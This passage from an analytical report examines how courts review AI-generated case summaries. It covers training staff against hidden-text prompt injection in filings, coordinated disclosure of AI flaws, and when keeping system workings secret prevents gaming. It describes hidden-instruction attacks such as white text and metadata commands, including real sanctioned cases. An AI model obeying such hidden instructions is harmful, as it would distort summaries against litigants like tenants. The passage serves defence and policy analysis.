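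Courts with heavy caseloads also miss errors that nobody has tried to hide. American courts can issue a default judgment when a defendant never responds to a lawsuit. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted one. They found 37 with errors that needed correcting before judgment, four with inconsistencies that called for a smaller award, and four with major defects. The audit covers one court and one kind of case, so these figures aren't a general error rate. Default cases are also unusual because no opposing party is looking for mistakes.

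### Recognising a wrong output

A clerk with enough time still has to notice that the AI's output is wrong, and this seems to be harder when the clerk sees the output before forming a view. In the imaginary court, the clerk always sees the AI's summary and label first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people judged a series of defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. Professional judges are open to similar influences. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges whose decisions were affected by anchoring (relying too heavily on the first figure they saw) and by how a question was framed.

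The clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
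|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust. However, a court tool that is wrong only once in a thousand filings might be more dangerous in this respect, because clerks would have less reason to stay alert.

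*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI output the harder it is to verify. The AI's explanations don't reliably help, and can increase trust in wrong advice. A court would therefore gain little by asking a model to justify its summary. Page references are more useful because a clerk can check them in seconds.

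Checking face recognition results is especially hard because the software selects people who look alike. In 2015 David White and colleagues studied this task using a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants looked for a matching face in lists produced by the software, and made errors more than 50% of the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specialist facial examiners did better by 20 percentage points. Daily practice therefore doesn't seem to be enough, though the specialists' results may reflect how their employers selected them as well as their training.

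### Willingness to overrule the tool

Other research suggests that officials are willing to disagree with a machine. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, finds no evidence that judges who receive risk scores for defendants rely on them too much. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of judges who had no recommendation. In a laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Another study found that the scores influenced judges less over time.

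Caseworkers may be no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than a human expert's. In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments, one with 1,345 civil servants, and found no sign of such a preference. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary of algorithms.

These results are encouraging for risk scores, but they apply only partly to summaries. A judge considers a risk score alongside the case file, whereas a busy clerk may read a summary instead of the file. The field trial also measured reactions to ordinary advice, not to advice that one of the parties had corrupted.

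Reviewers who often overrule an AI tool protect against attacks only if they overrule it in the right cases. If an attack causes one label in 1,000 and a clerk changes 30% of the labels at random, the clerk changes 300 labels and still has a 70% chance of missing the one caused by the attack. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges in which only some did better than the algorithm. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicted little about misconduct.

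Willingness to overrule is probably the easiest of the four conditions for a court to meet. Courts are much less likely to meet the conditions of time and recognition, and a clerk's willingness to overrule a summary doesn't help if the clerk has no reason to suspect it.

### What makes a review effective

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça is more cautious than CIJMG. It considers human supervision central but not sufficient, and warns that supervision can become a formality when caseloads are high. To prevent this, it wants reviewers to have the source of each statement, markers for suspicious passages and uncertain points, and a description of how the tool should behave. It also wants them trained, since an untrained reviewer may not recognise an abnormal output.

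In the imaginary court, the clerk might see a summary with a page link beside each fact, an empty field for the deadline, and a notice that the software withheld a line on page 12. Checking those three things would take perhaps two of the clerk's ten minutes.

Given what Agudo and colleagues found, the court could also have the clerk label a random tenth of filings before seeing the tool's suggestion. Doing this for every filing would take too much time, but a tenth is enough to measure how often the clerk and the tool disagree when neither has influenced the other.

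The state court of Rondônia adopted a different kind of sampling in November 2025, six months before the fines in Parauapebas. TJRO's *Segurança de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial no contexto judiciário* (2025) requires human review of every AI result and adds statistical sampling of outputs to find inconsistencies and unusual patterns. A sample is a poor way to catch a single attack. If staff carefully check 1% of summaries, they have a 1% chance of examining any particular manipulated one. But if a law firm manipulates 40 summaries, the chance that at least one is in the sample is

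1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

The parties to a case may be the best reviewers, because they know the case and have a strong motive to read carefully. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings that contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. The R Street Institute treats this as an example of over-reliance on AI, and notes that litigants pointed out the errors. The tenant is more likely than any clerk to notice that a summary omits Friday's eviction, provided that the portal sends the summary in time and makes it easy to object. Review by the parties gives much less protection to a tenant who is ill, cannot read the language well or has no internet access.

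### What official guidance teaches

In its note, TJRO lists five known prompt injection techniques, including white text and instructions in metadata. The court tells judges and staff to look for discrepancies between the case file and the AI's results, and adds prompt injection to their continuing training. Developers must test tools against known techniques before the court approves them. The court also decided to publicise the note widely and inform the state bar. The bar suspended a lawyer over hidden commands in June 2026, so the publicity did not deter everyone, but one case does not show how many others it deterred.

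The October 2025 edition of the guidance for judges in England and Wales, still current in August 2026, warns about white text. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, lists the warning among the changes from the April 2025 edition. The guidance also applies to clerks, judicial assistants and legal advisers, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). It defines white text and reminds judges that they are personally responsible for what they produce. It gives six signs that a litigant may have used AI to write a document, such as American spelling, but no signs of hidden text and no method of finding it. Adding one sentence with Sagin's advice to paste the text into a plain editor would fill that gap.

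Brazil's National Council of Justice has the fullest curriculum of the three. Its recommended topics are:

- the basics of prompt injection and other manipulation
- signs that somebody may have manipulated an output
- safe use of the tools, including how to limit the scope of a request
- keeping human control over what the tool produces
- how to record an incident and report it to technical staff

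The council wants people to take this training before they use a tool and to continue it afterwards, with further training for those who manage or audit models. Judicial schools would help develop the training, which would combine online teaching with practical materials and regular updates.

All three documents are written for courts, but other groups need different knowledge. The table lists what is likely to be most useful for each group to learn, based on the attacks described earlier.

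| Group | What the group controls | Most useful thing to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and clerks | The check on each summary and label | How to compare a summary with its source, and whom to tell about anything odd |
| Police officers | The original statement, recording or picture | To keep the original and establish where it came from before an AI processes it |
| Procurement staff | The contract | To ask how long the supplier's testers spent attacking the product, and whether they could adapt their attacks |
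| Developers | Text extraction, retrieval and permissions | To treat every filing as untrusted, including those already in the court's database |
| Lawyers | Their filings and their own AI tools | To check the other side's files for hidden text before giving them to a chatbot |

Some bar associations also use training as an alternative to punishment. CIJMG describes how a lawyer in the Brazilian state of Goiás who files false information generated by AI can avoid disciplinary proceedings by formally retracting it and taking a course on ethical AI use. This makes sense for a lawyer who trusted a chatbot's invented precedents, but it would be nearly useless for one who hid an instruction, because that lawyer already understands the technology well enough.

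### Whether training works

There is very little direct evidence on whether training helps people catch attacks on AI. The closest study of judges is the Pakistani trial, which tested training in the ordinary use of a tool. Mehmood and colleagues randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups: 1,197 got a chatbot called JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it, 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 got only the general course. The JudgeGPT course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with practical assignments. It repeatedly covered invented citations and the need to check sources.

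Judges who took the specific course sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 from those who had the chatbot but only the general course. The specific course also shifted their use towards summarising and improving text, and away from open-ended legal questions, where mistakes are harder to check. Districts with the median share of these judges resolved about 6.3% more cases than they otherwise would have, and appeals did not increase. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* adds that training made judges more likely to decide cases themselves and use the AI only to write up their reasons. In about a fifth of requests, judges still asked it to evaluate decisions or draft reasoning.

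The trial did not include manipulated documents, and its results have mixed implications for prompt injection. Summarising is less likely than legal research to produce an invented precedent, but a judge who asks for a summary of a party's document exposes the chatbot to any instructions hidden in it. The trained judges also used the chatbot far more. A course that teaches only about a model's own mistakes could therefore increase a court's exposure to attacks.

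### The phishing trials

Phishing emails trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password, and employers have for years trained staff to recognise them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of this training. Over eight months, UC San Diego Health sent simulated phishing emails to 19,789 employees randomly assigned to five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked a link immediately saw training material. This was either a page to read or an interactive exercise, and it covered either phishing in general or the email they had just fallen for. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

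On average, the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a relative reduction of about 9.5%. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a fake request to reset an Outlook password, but 31% clicked on a fake change to the holiday policy. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. All staff also had to take a yearly security course, and those who had just taken it did no better than those who had taken it many months before.

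One reason is that few people engaged with the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later than people who received one but did not finish it. The difference could partly be because more careful people are more likely to finish. However, finishing a page of reading material brought no such improvement, which suggests that the interactive exercise taught people something.

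In many earlier laboratory studies, volunteers got better at spotting phishing after training, though some of these gains disappeared within one to five months. Large workplace trials have been less encouraging. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 employees by Lain and colleagues, in which people who received training did worse than those who received none. In a smaller follow-up, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again. A reminder that attacks exist may therefore provide most of the benefit.

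### How far these results apply to courts

Clerks are in some ways worse placed to spot an attack than the hospital's employees. A phishing email is visible to the person it targets, while a clerk may see only the summary that an attack produced. It is also easier to recognise a suspicious message than to notice that a plausible text has left something out.

Courts should do better than hospitals in other ways. Checking documents is already part of a clerk's job, while nurses have to check emails alongside their main work. Courts can also get people to take a course seriously. In Pakistan, more than 95% of enrolled judges submitted at least one assignment, although the researchers offered certificates and the chance of a trip to Zurich as incentives.

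A small improvement from training also helps more in a court than against phishing emails. An attacker who emails 100 employees needs only one of them to click. The chance of at least one click is above 99.9% whether each employee has a 10% chance of clicking or, after training, an 8.3% chance. A hidden instruction usually has to get past one clerk, so any reduction in the clerk's errors reduces successful attacks in the same proportion.

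Still, the hospital's results suggest that a yearly course or a general awareness campaign will achieve little. The National Council of Justice launched such a campaign, on cybersecurity throughout the judiciary, for November 2026, according to Justiça em Foco's *CNJ lança mês de conscientização em segurança cibernética no Judiciário* (2026). Short practical exercises on the court's own tool seem more promising. For example, a supervisor could give clerks ten summaries, two of which leave something out, along with the source documents, and discuss the results straight afterwards. The court should hold back the exercises from some clerks at first, as a control group, so that it can tell whether later improvements come from the training or from easier examples.

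### Whether teaching attacks spreads them

Anyone who teaches people to recognise an attack also tells them it is possible. CIJMG's note goes further by printing two sample commands in full. A lawyer who had never thought of cheating this way could copy one into a petition. The run of Brazilian cases since May 2026 also followed a good deal of publicity. This is an argument for courts to improve their tools quietly and train only a few specialists.

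The timing is weak evidence, since more searching could also explain the run of cases. Anyone who can change the colour of text can use the basic method, researchers were using it in scientific papers before these cases, and news reports have quoted the command from Parauapebas. Not telling clerks about it would therefore keep very little from attackers, and would leave the people who check the summaries unaware that a document can contain text they can't see.

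The objection is stronger for details that are not yet public. A clerk needs to know that hidden text exists, what a distorted summary might look like and whom to call. Neither clerks nor lawyers on a training course need a wording that currently gets past the court's tool. Engineers need it, and the court should share it only with them until they have fixed the flaw. Giving working attacks to every clerk would also increase the risk from insiders. CIJMG could have described its two examples instead of printing them, with almost no loss.

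### Training compared with changes to the system

Attacks through the landlord's annex allow a rough comparison. By the court's earlier estimate, they harm one household a year, and each succeeds only if the clerk overlooks the missing date. If training reduces the clerk's oversights by 9.5%, as at the hospital, the result is

1 × 0.905 ≈ 0.9 households a year

Training therefore prevents about 0.1 expected victims a year at this court. If its ten clerks each spend one day a year on the course, that is about 0.01 per day of staff time. Engineers who separate the parties' documents prevent 0.025 per day of work in the first year alone, as calculated earlier. The separation also keeps working when clerks are busy and forget their training. The 9.5% figure comes from a different task, so the effect on clerks may differ, but it would have to be more than two and a half times as large to match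 the engineers' first year.

Some of the most useful training teaches fixed routines that don't depend on staff being vigilant. A clerk who always calls lawyers back on a registered number protects a wife's address without having to judge whether a voice sounds suspicious. Police officers who always keep the original file don't have to guess which witness statement contains a trap. Such routines are easier to teach than permanent suspicion, and a supervisor can check whether staff follow them.

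The advantage of human review over these measures is that people sometimes notice things nobody anticipated. The judge in Connecticut found Elliott's hidden instruction because the spacing on a printed page looked odd, though no rule had told him to look for that. A court should give its clerks enough time to look into anything that seems odd, but it should also set up the tool so that a tenant doesn't lose their flat when a clerk misses something.

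## Disclosure of flaws, incidents and how systems work

Someone who finds a problem with a public AI tool has to decide whom to tell and how much to say. The problem may be a flaw, which is a weakness an attacker could use, or an incident, which is an attack or failure that has already happened. Agencies also have to decide how much to disclose about how a system works, including its inputs, instructions and code. All of this information can help both attackers and defenders.

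| Disclosure | What attackers may gain | What defenders may gain |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw: the court's tool copies text from confidential documents | An attack route they had not found | A chance to repair or restrict the tool |
| An incident: a landlord hid an instruction in an annex | An idea to copy, and a hint about what the court can detect | A warning for other courts, and evidence for the tenant |
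| Workings: the score at which an agency investigates a claim | A number to stay below | Outsiders who find mistakes, and claimants who can contest a decision |

### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers usually report flaws through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix a flaw privately before publishing it. Suppose an adviser at a tenants' charity sees that a summary from the imaginary court quotes a tenant's medical letter, which the landlord is not allowed to read. The process would go like this:

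1. The adviser saves the summary and notes the case number, but doesn't try to make the tool do it again in a live case.
2. The adviser writes privately to an address that the court publishes for such reports.
3. The court confirms that it has received the report, reproduces the fault on its shadow copy and decides how serious it is.
4. The court and the adviser agree on a publication date. In ordinary software, 45 or 90 days after the report is common.
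5. The court repairs or restricts the tool, and warns the supplier and other courts that use it. It also tells the tenant about the leak.
6. The court and the adviser publish an account of the flaw.

The adviser agrees to wait before publishing the flaw, and the court accepts that it will become public at a deadline even if the repair is late. Without a deadline, a court could leave the flaw unrepaired for years.

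Fixing a flaw can also reveal it, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program. PentesterLab (2026), a training site for security testers, warns that AI has made it much easier to turn small pieces of public information into a working attack. A court that installs its supplier's updates a month late is therefore more exposed than it used to be.

### What is different about AI flaws

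Many AI flaws have no complete fix, so there may be no repair to wait for before disclosing them. Conventional security has a few such problems. Sinha and colleagues cite Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks, which is insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers block the known attacks on these systems and add safeguards that make new ones harder. For AI flaws, Sinha and colleagues recommend longer disclosure periods and coordination among more organisations.

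A longer period is reasonable before publishing the exact wording of an attack, but it could become an excuse to disclose nothing. The court may never make its model immune to instructions in filings, but within days it can stop the tool from retrieving confidential documents. The disclosure deadline should therefore depend on how long it takes to restrict the tool. After that, the adviser can publish what went wrong and withhold any wording that still works elsewhere.

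Many systems may also share one model. If ten courts use the same product and someone reports a flaw to one of them, the report protects only that court unless the court passes it on. The same flaw may affect other companies' products. A developer that has released a model's weights for anyone to download can't recall the copies, so each organisation that runs one has to add its own safeguards.

Telling everyone has a cost too. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the details before the others have protected themselves, the chance of a leak with 30 recipients is

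1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

The court can reduce this risk by sending the attack itself only to the supplier and the model's developer. The other courts need to know only which function to switch off.

Finally, it is often unclear who should receive a report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Many AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that some of these systems existed. The forms had between seven and 53 questions. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, though a clerk might want anonymity when reporting an employer's tool. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Longpre and colleagues conclude that AI flaw reporting is decades behind flaw reporting for ordinary software.

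Longpre and colleagues designed a single form with six required questions that can send the same report to several developers, security bodies and databases. The person reporting the flaw chooses the recipients. By default, the tool stores nothing, because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations while designing it, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

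None of those organisations was a court. Developers want to know which model and version failed and how the user reached it, and the form can't give a court's users this information. The adviser at the tenants' charity knows none of it and may not even know that the summary came from an AI. The court should therefore take reports in plain language, add the technical details itself and forward them.

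### Protecting people who test in good faith

People who look for flaws in an AI system without the company's permission risk a lawsuit or a closed account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to take legal action against researchers, or suspend their accounts, for good-faith safety research that follows established disclosure practices. The proposal's most important condition is that companies must not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith, which Meta and Anthropic had at the time.

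Matthew Elliott, who lost the right to file electronically in Connecticut over his hidden instructions, told the judge that he was a dutiful citizen auditing the court's AI, according to Berman. Some earlier orders in his case had contained only the word "DENIED", and he said he needed to find out whether anyone was really reviewing his filings. His suspicion was not absurd, since courts in California have tested AI on motions and refused to say whether the plaintiffs knew.

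Three things usually separate a tester from an attacker, and Elliott's account fails on all of them.

**Permission.** Nobody had authorised the test. Elliott could have asked the court in visible words whether it used AI.

He stood to gain from the attack, because an AI that followed his text would have helped him win his motion. An auditor who only wanted to know whether an AI was reading could have asked it to put the word "artichoke" in its summary. Testers may earn money, and many companies pay rewards for finding flaws, but testers should not benefit from the attack itself.

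**Prompt reporting.** Elliott did not report the test and explained it only after the judge had found the hidden text. He hid text again after an order specifically warned him about it, which the judge called "stunning".

Elliott's hidden greeting on the morning of the hearing was much closer to a harmless test. If he had started with something like it and told the clerk the same day, the case would have been harder to judge. He would still have lacked permission, but there is a serious objection to requiring it. An institution that secretly uses AI is the least likely to authorise a test that would expose that use. Journalists often investigate without permission for this reason.

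In a live case, however, the other side has not agreed to take part. A hidden instruction may reach the opponent's AI as well as the court's, and even a harmless one makes the opponent's lawyer spend time finding out what it does. People who file documents also have duties that no promise from an AI company can remove. Bush and Gray report that the judge found Elliott's conduct irreconcilable with the good-faith certification Connecticut requires for court filings.

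A court can meet much of the objection by giving permission in advance. It could open a copy of its portal, filled with made-up cases, to the public and promise not to punish anyone who tests only there, reports a flaw within a week and keeps the details private until the agreed date. Someone outside the court's management should decide disputes about good faith. To answer the question Elliott said he was investigating, the court should also state on its website whether AI reads filings and what a person then does with the result.

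### Recording an attack in the case file

When a court's tool finds hidden text, a clerk could quietly remove it and carry on. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça, Brazil's judicial council, advises courts to certify the discovery in the case file, which means adding a formal note that the judge and the parties can read. It argues that separating suspicious text from the rest is useful mainly when they know about it. The certificate could include:

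- the document and its number in the court's system
- the kind of content, such as invisible text or unusual metadata
- whether the tool withheld the content, discarded it or processed it under controls
- the date and time, and the versions of the model and of the court's instructions

The council limits this advice to recording the fact, and the judge decides whether anyone deserves a penalty. This protects a tenant who innocently files a landlord's letter containing a hidden command, because the tenant can explain where the letter came from before anyone treats the filing as misconduct. The certificate also lets the other party ask whether the text affected an earlier summary.

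But a certificate gives the attacker feedback. A lawyer who tries a different hiding place in each of 20 cases and gets certificates in 17 learns which three to use again. The court can limit this feedback by certifying only the text, its location and whether the model read it, and keeping the names and settings of its filters in an internal record. Secretly removing the text would hide little from the lawyer, since the summaries already give some indication of what worked, and it would leave the opponent uninformed.

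The council's internal record of an incident contains more detail than the certificate and lets engineers rerun the attack. It also includes the model's settings, the alerts, the steps staff took to contain the damage, and a hash of the relevant passages (a short code calculated from the text, which changes if anyone alters the text). The parties usually don't need these details. Serious incidents may also be reported to the judiciary's national centre for cyber incidents.

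Certification covers only what a court detects. If both the scanner and the clerk miss an instruction, the file will contain a misleading summary and no certificate.

### What incident databases record and miss

Public databases collect incidents from many countries, so a court in Portugal could learn from an incident in Brazil. Their entries on hidden instructions are useful warnings, but they don't reliably show how common such incidents are.

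The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1497* (2026) covers the Parauapebas petition. It names the tool and the court, and describes how Galileu detected the text and alerted the judge. Its only source is a report from the court that developed Galileu. The entry says the judge reviewed the material before imposing any consequences, but it does not mention the fine.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that summarises news about AI incidents and labels the summaries as AI-generated. Its summary *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* covers the same petition and includes the fine. It states that the hidden command "intentionally misled" the court's AI, but the court says its tool kept the text from the model. It also presents the court's tool as the target, although the command was more likely a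 trap for the defendant's lawyer.

The databases also count attempts that had no effect. The OECD monitor classifies the Bahia case as an incident because the attempt itself harmed the judicial process, even though it did not influence the AI's output. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) covers Elliott's filings, although that court does not use AI to read them. Including attempts is sensible because an attack that fails in one court may succeed in another. But the totals can't show how often attacks work because, like court rulings, they omit successful attacks that nobody noticed.

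The entries would be much more useful to defenders if each one also recorded whether a model read the text, whether its output changed, whether software or a person found the attack, and who supplied the account. For Parauapebas, an editor could then mark "the model did not read the text" as the developer's claim.

### Whether secrecy prevents gaming

Agencies often say that they can't explain how their systems work because people would game them. America's Internal Revenue Service, for example, uses a score to choose which tax returns to audit, and keeps both the formula and people's own scores secret. The argument goes roughly like this:

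1. Publishing a system's workings tells people what affects its decisions.
2. People who know this can change what the system measures.
3. Those changes lead to worse decisions.
4. Secrecy keeps the knowledge from people who would misuse it.
5. The harm that secrecy prevents is greater than the harm it does.
6. So the agency should keep the workings secret.

Cofone and Strandburg attack the argument mainly at its second and third steps. They distinguish signals, which a person can influence, from indices, which a person can't. A claimant can choose which bank account to use but can't choose their age. Even for signals, gaming makes sense only when

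chance that the change works × value of a better decision > cost of the change

Many useful signals are hard to alter, and someone trying to change a complex model's output may have to alter a dozen at once. Some changes also improve the decision. If prisoners learn that the parole board's model rewards good behaviour and they behave well for years, they may deserve the better score.

van den Boom, in *The right to game AI-systems*, goes further and argues that gaming can be a legitimate form of resistance in areas such as health and welfare. The invented benefits model makes this easy to sympathise with. If the woman who had moved between refuges four times reported only one move, the agency would make a better decision about her. But she would have to make a false statement, which could cost her the benefit, and a gang could use the same trick. Correcting the model or giving her a quick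 appeal would help her without that risk.

Cofone and Strandburg also object to treating disclosure as all or nothing. An agency can usually reveal what its model predicts, because the people being assessed cannot change that choice. Their example is a parole model that is supposed to predict violent crime but actually predicts any new arrest. Knowing this doesn't help prisoners cheat, but it lets the public debate whether arrests are a fair measure.

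Their argument is weaker for benefits than for parole. They think people are unlikely to be able to falsify a model's input data, because in many settings someone else collects it, but benefit claimants fill in much of it themselves. Complexity also offers little protection against a gang that has obtained a working copy of the model, since software can search for inputs that produce a low score without anyone understanding the formula.

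### Kerckhoffs and Swire

The fourth step assumes that secrecy works. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured everything except the key. Soldiers can change a stolen key in a minute, but replacing every cipher machine takes months. Security engineers generalise his argument as a warning against "security through obscurity".

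The principle doesn't fully apply to fraud scoring. A key can be random, but a fraud score has to depend on things that are connected with fraud, so the agency can't change its inputs whenever it likes. Random checks are the closest equivalent to a key, because everyone can know that the agency picks 2% of claims by lottery without knowing which ones.

Military commanders have good reasons for another kind of secrecy, such as hiding the locations of a base's booby traps. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, tries to reconcile the two traditions by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The table gives his four cases, with examples from the imaginary court.

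| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the white-text trick that newspapers have already described | Open source: the tool's error rates |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: which filings staff will check by hand this week | Information sharing: a wording that currently gets past the tool |

The court should publish its error rates, keep the list of manual checks secret, and share the working attack only with people who can stop it. Publishing what is already in the newspapers would make little difference.

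Swire also explains why secrecy protects a military base better than most software. A hidden trap works well against the first attack, but attackers who can easily try again will learn where the traps are. An organised fraudster with hundreds of stolen identities can test a benefits agency's system in this way, while an honest claimant gets one decision and no explanation. Secrecy can therefore hide the system's workings mainly from the people who would use that knowledge to correct a mistake.

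### A fraud threshold

If the benefits agency published its model's threshold and weights, a gang filing six claims per bank account would see at once that three per account is safe. The gang would have to lose some claims to learn this if the agency kept them secret. Secrecy delays the gang, and it is more useful if the agency changes the threshold often.

Honest claimants gain little from knowing the threshold, and much more from knowing what the model predicts, where its data comes from, how often it is wrong about people like them and how to correct their own record. Swire's distinction between military secrecy and open-source disclosure therefore supports keeping the threshold secret and publishing most of the other information.

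Giving reasons for individual checks is harder. A family that shares an account needs to know that this triggered the check, so that it can explain. But if the agency sends a reason with every check, a gang with 100 claims can use those reasons to learn how the model works. The agency could instead give reasons once a claimant has contested a delay or refusal and had their identity confirmed. These conditions are easy for a real family to meet but difficult for someone using 100 stolen identities.

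### A court summariser's instructions

The Brazilian council wants filters to stop AI tools from revealing passages of their internal instructions. This is sensible, because someone who knows the exact wording can imitate it more convincingly. But a court should not rely on the instructions staying secret, because the supplier's staff can read them and a patient litigant can infer much of them. By Kerckhoffs's reasoning, the tool should stay safe even if attackers have read its instructions, so the court should never put a password or confidential name in them.

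Litigants have a legitimate interest in some of the prompt's content. If the prompt limits the model to listing three arguments, a tenant with five arguments needs to know to put the best ones first. The court can publish that rule in plain language without publishing the whole prompt.

A dispute may require more disclosure. In May 2026, an American federal court ordered an environmental group to hand over the prompts its expert witness had used to analyse documents, because they were part of her method. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) notes that the court has since suspended the order while it considers an objection. The comparison with a court's own tool is imperfect, because an expert's report is evidence that one side asks the court to believe, whereas a summary may be closer to a clerk's private notes, which parties normally can't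 demand. But in the imaginary court, the summary goes to every party and can influence how soon a judge sees a case. A tenant who lost a flat after a misleading summary would therefore have a good argument for seeing the instructions behind it.

### What experts found in New York's DNA software

The gaming argument is weakest for DNA software. A suspect can't change their DNA after learning how a program compares it, so the most important input is an index in Cofone and Strandburg's sense. A laboratory may have other reasons for secrecy. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes secrecy for security from secrecy for competitive advantage, such as protecting trade secrets. A court should ask which reason a developer is relying on, because a trade secret protects the developer's income but doesn't make the evidence safer.

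New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyse samples containing several people's DNA. The non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that the office used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 to 2017 and successfully opposed defence requests to examine the source code. In July 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant to Kevin Johnson's case, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. The office's laboratory then had to give the code to his lawyers.

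The defence experts found a function in FST that nobody outside the laboratory had known about. FST normally compared DNA at 15 locations, but the function dropped any location where the population frequencies of the detected variants added up to 97% or more for any of four ethnic groups. This contradicted the method the laboratory had described in sworn testimony and publications. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues report in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that the laboratory changed the program in 2011, soon after it went into use, without telling the state commission that had approved it. The laboratory later said that no report was necessary because the change did not affect the methodology.

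Matthews and colleagues, who include two defence lawyers, ran the program with the function on and off. They used the laboratory's own 439 test mixtures, whose contributors they knew. The function dropped data in 104 of them, or 24%. They compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed, making 28,000 comparisons. A false inclusion is a result that wrongly favours the view that the person contributed.

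| | Function off | Function on |
|---|---|---|
| False inclusions | 23 | 23 |
| With "limited" support | 18 | 14 |
| With "moderate" or stronger support | 5 | 9 |

Matthews and colleagues conclude that the function skewed results against innocent people, but their counts support only the narrower claim that it made several false inclusions look stronger without increasing their number. Five comparisons newly pointed to an innocent person, while about as many stopped doing so. These numbers are small, and the researchers found no sign that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage the defence.

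Even a modest effect matters to the defendant, who could not have known that the program had dropped data in their case. The laboratory had published a description of its method, but this did not help because the program did something different.

### Access under a court order

A defendant can sometimes challenge evidence without it being made public. Judge Caproni first issued a protective order that let the defence examine the code but barred the parties from sharing or discussing it. *Declaration of Nathaniel Adams and Jeanna Matthews* (2021) states that Adams inspected the code of both FST and STRmix, another DNA program, under protective orders in federal cases.

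This arrangement suits a single trial because experts can look for mistakes that matter to the defendant without the developer's competitors learning anything. It would also suit the benefits threshold, since an independent expert could check whether the agency had applied it correctly without telling the claimant the number. The disadvantage is that the claimant would have to trust the expert, because people can't easily tell their lawyer what is wrong with a rule they have never seen.

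The order's main weakness was that Johnson's experts, who had found a fault that could affect about 1,350 cases, could not warn the other defendants. Caproni lifted the order in 2017 after ProPublica argued that the public had an interest in the code. Christopher Flood, a defence lawyer, said in ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab’s Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* that everybody who had been the subject of an FST report, including those who had pleaded guilty, had a right to know how inaccurate it was. Publication also let outsiders check the experts' work. Matthews and colleagues downloaded the published code for their tests, and Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues (2020), in *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool*, studied the same function with a near copy of the program.

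A better order would use coordinated disclosure. It would keep the code confidential but let experts report a fault to the laboratory, its regulator and lawyers in other affected cases. If the laboratory had not dealt with the fault by a deadline set by the judge, the judge could consider publishing the relevant part of the code.

Laboratories could also reduce such disputes when they buy software. Matthews and colleagues recommend favouring products whose suppliers disclose test results and records of changes, and refusing contracts that forbid independent testing. They also want programs that can process hundreds of samples automatically. FST could not, so the researchers had to write extra software before they could test it.

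Even with access to the code, few defendants can pay an expert to read thousands of lines of it, and a public defender's office can't afford a new review for every client. The office could share one expert among many cases if each protective order lets the expert use what they learned in later cases.
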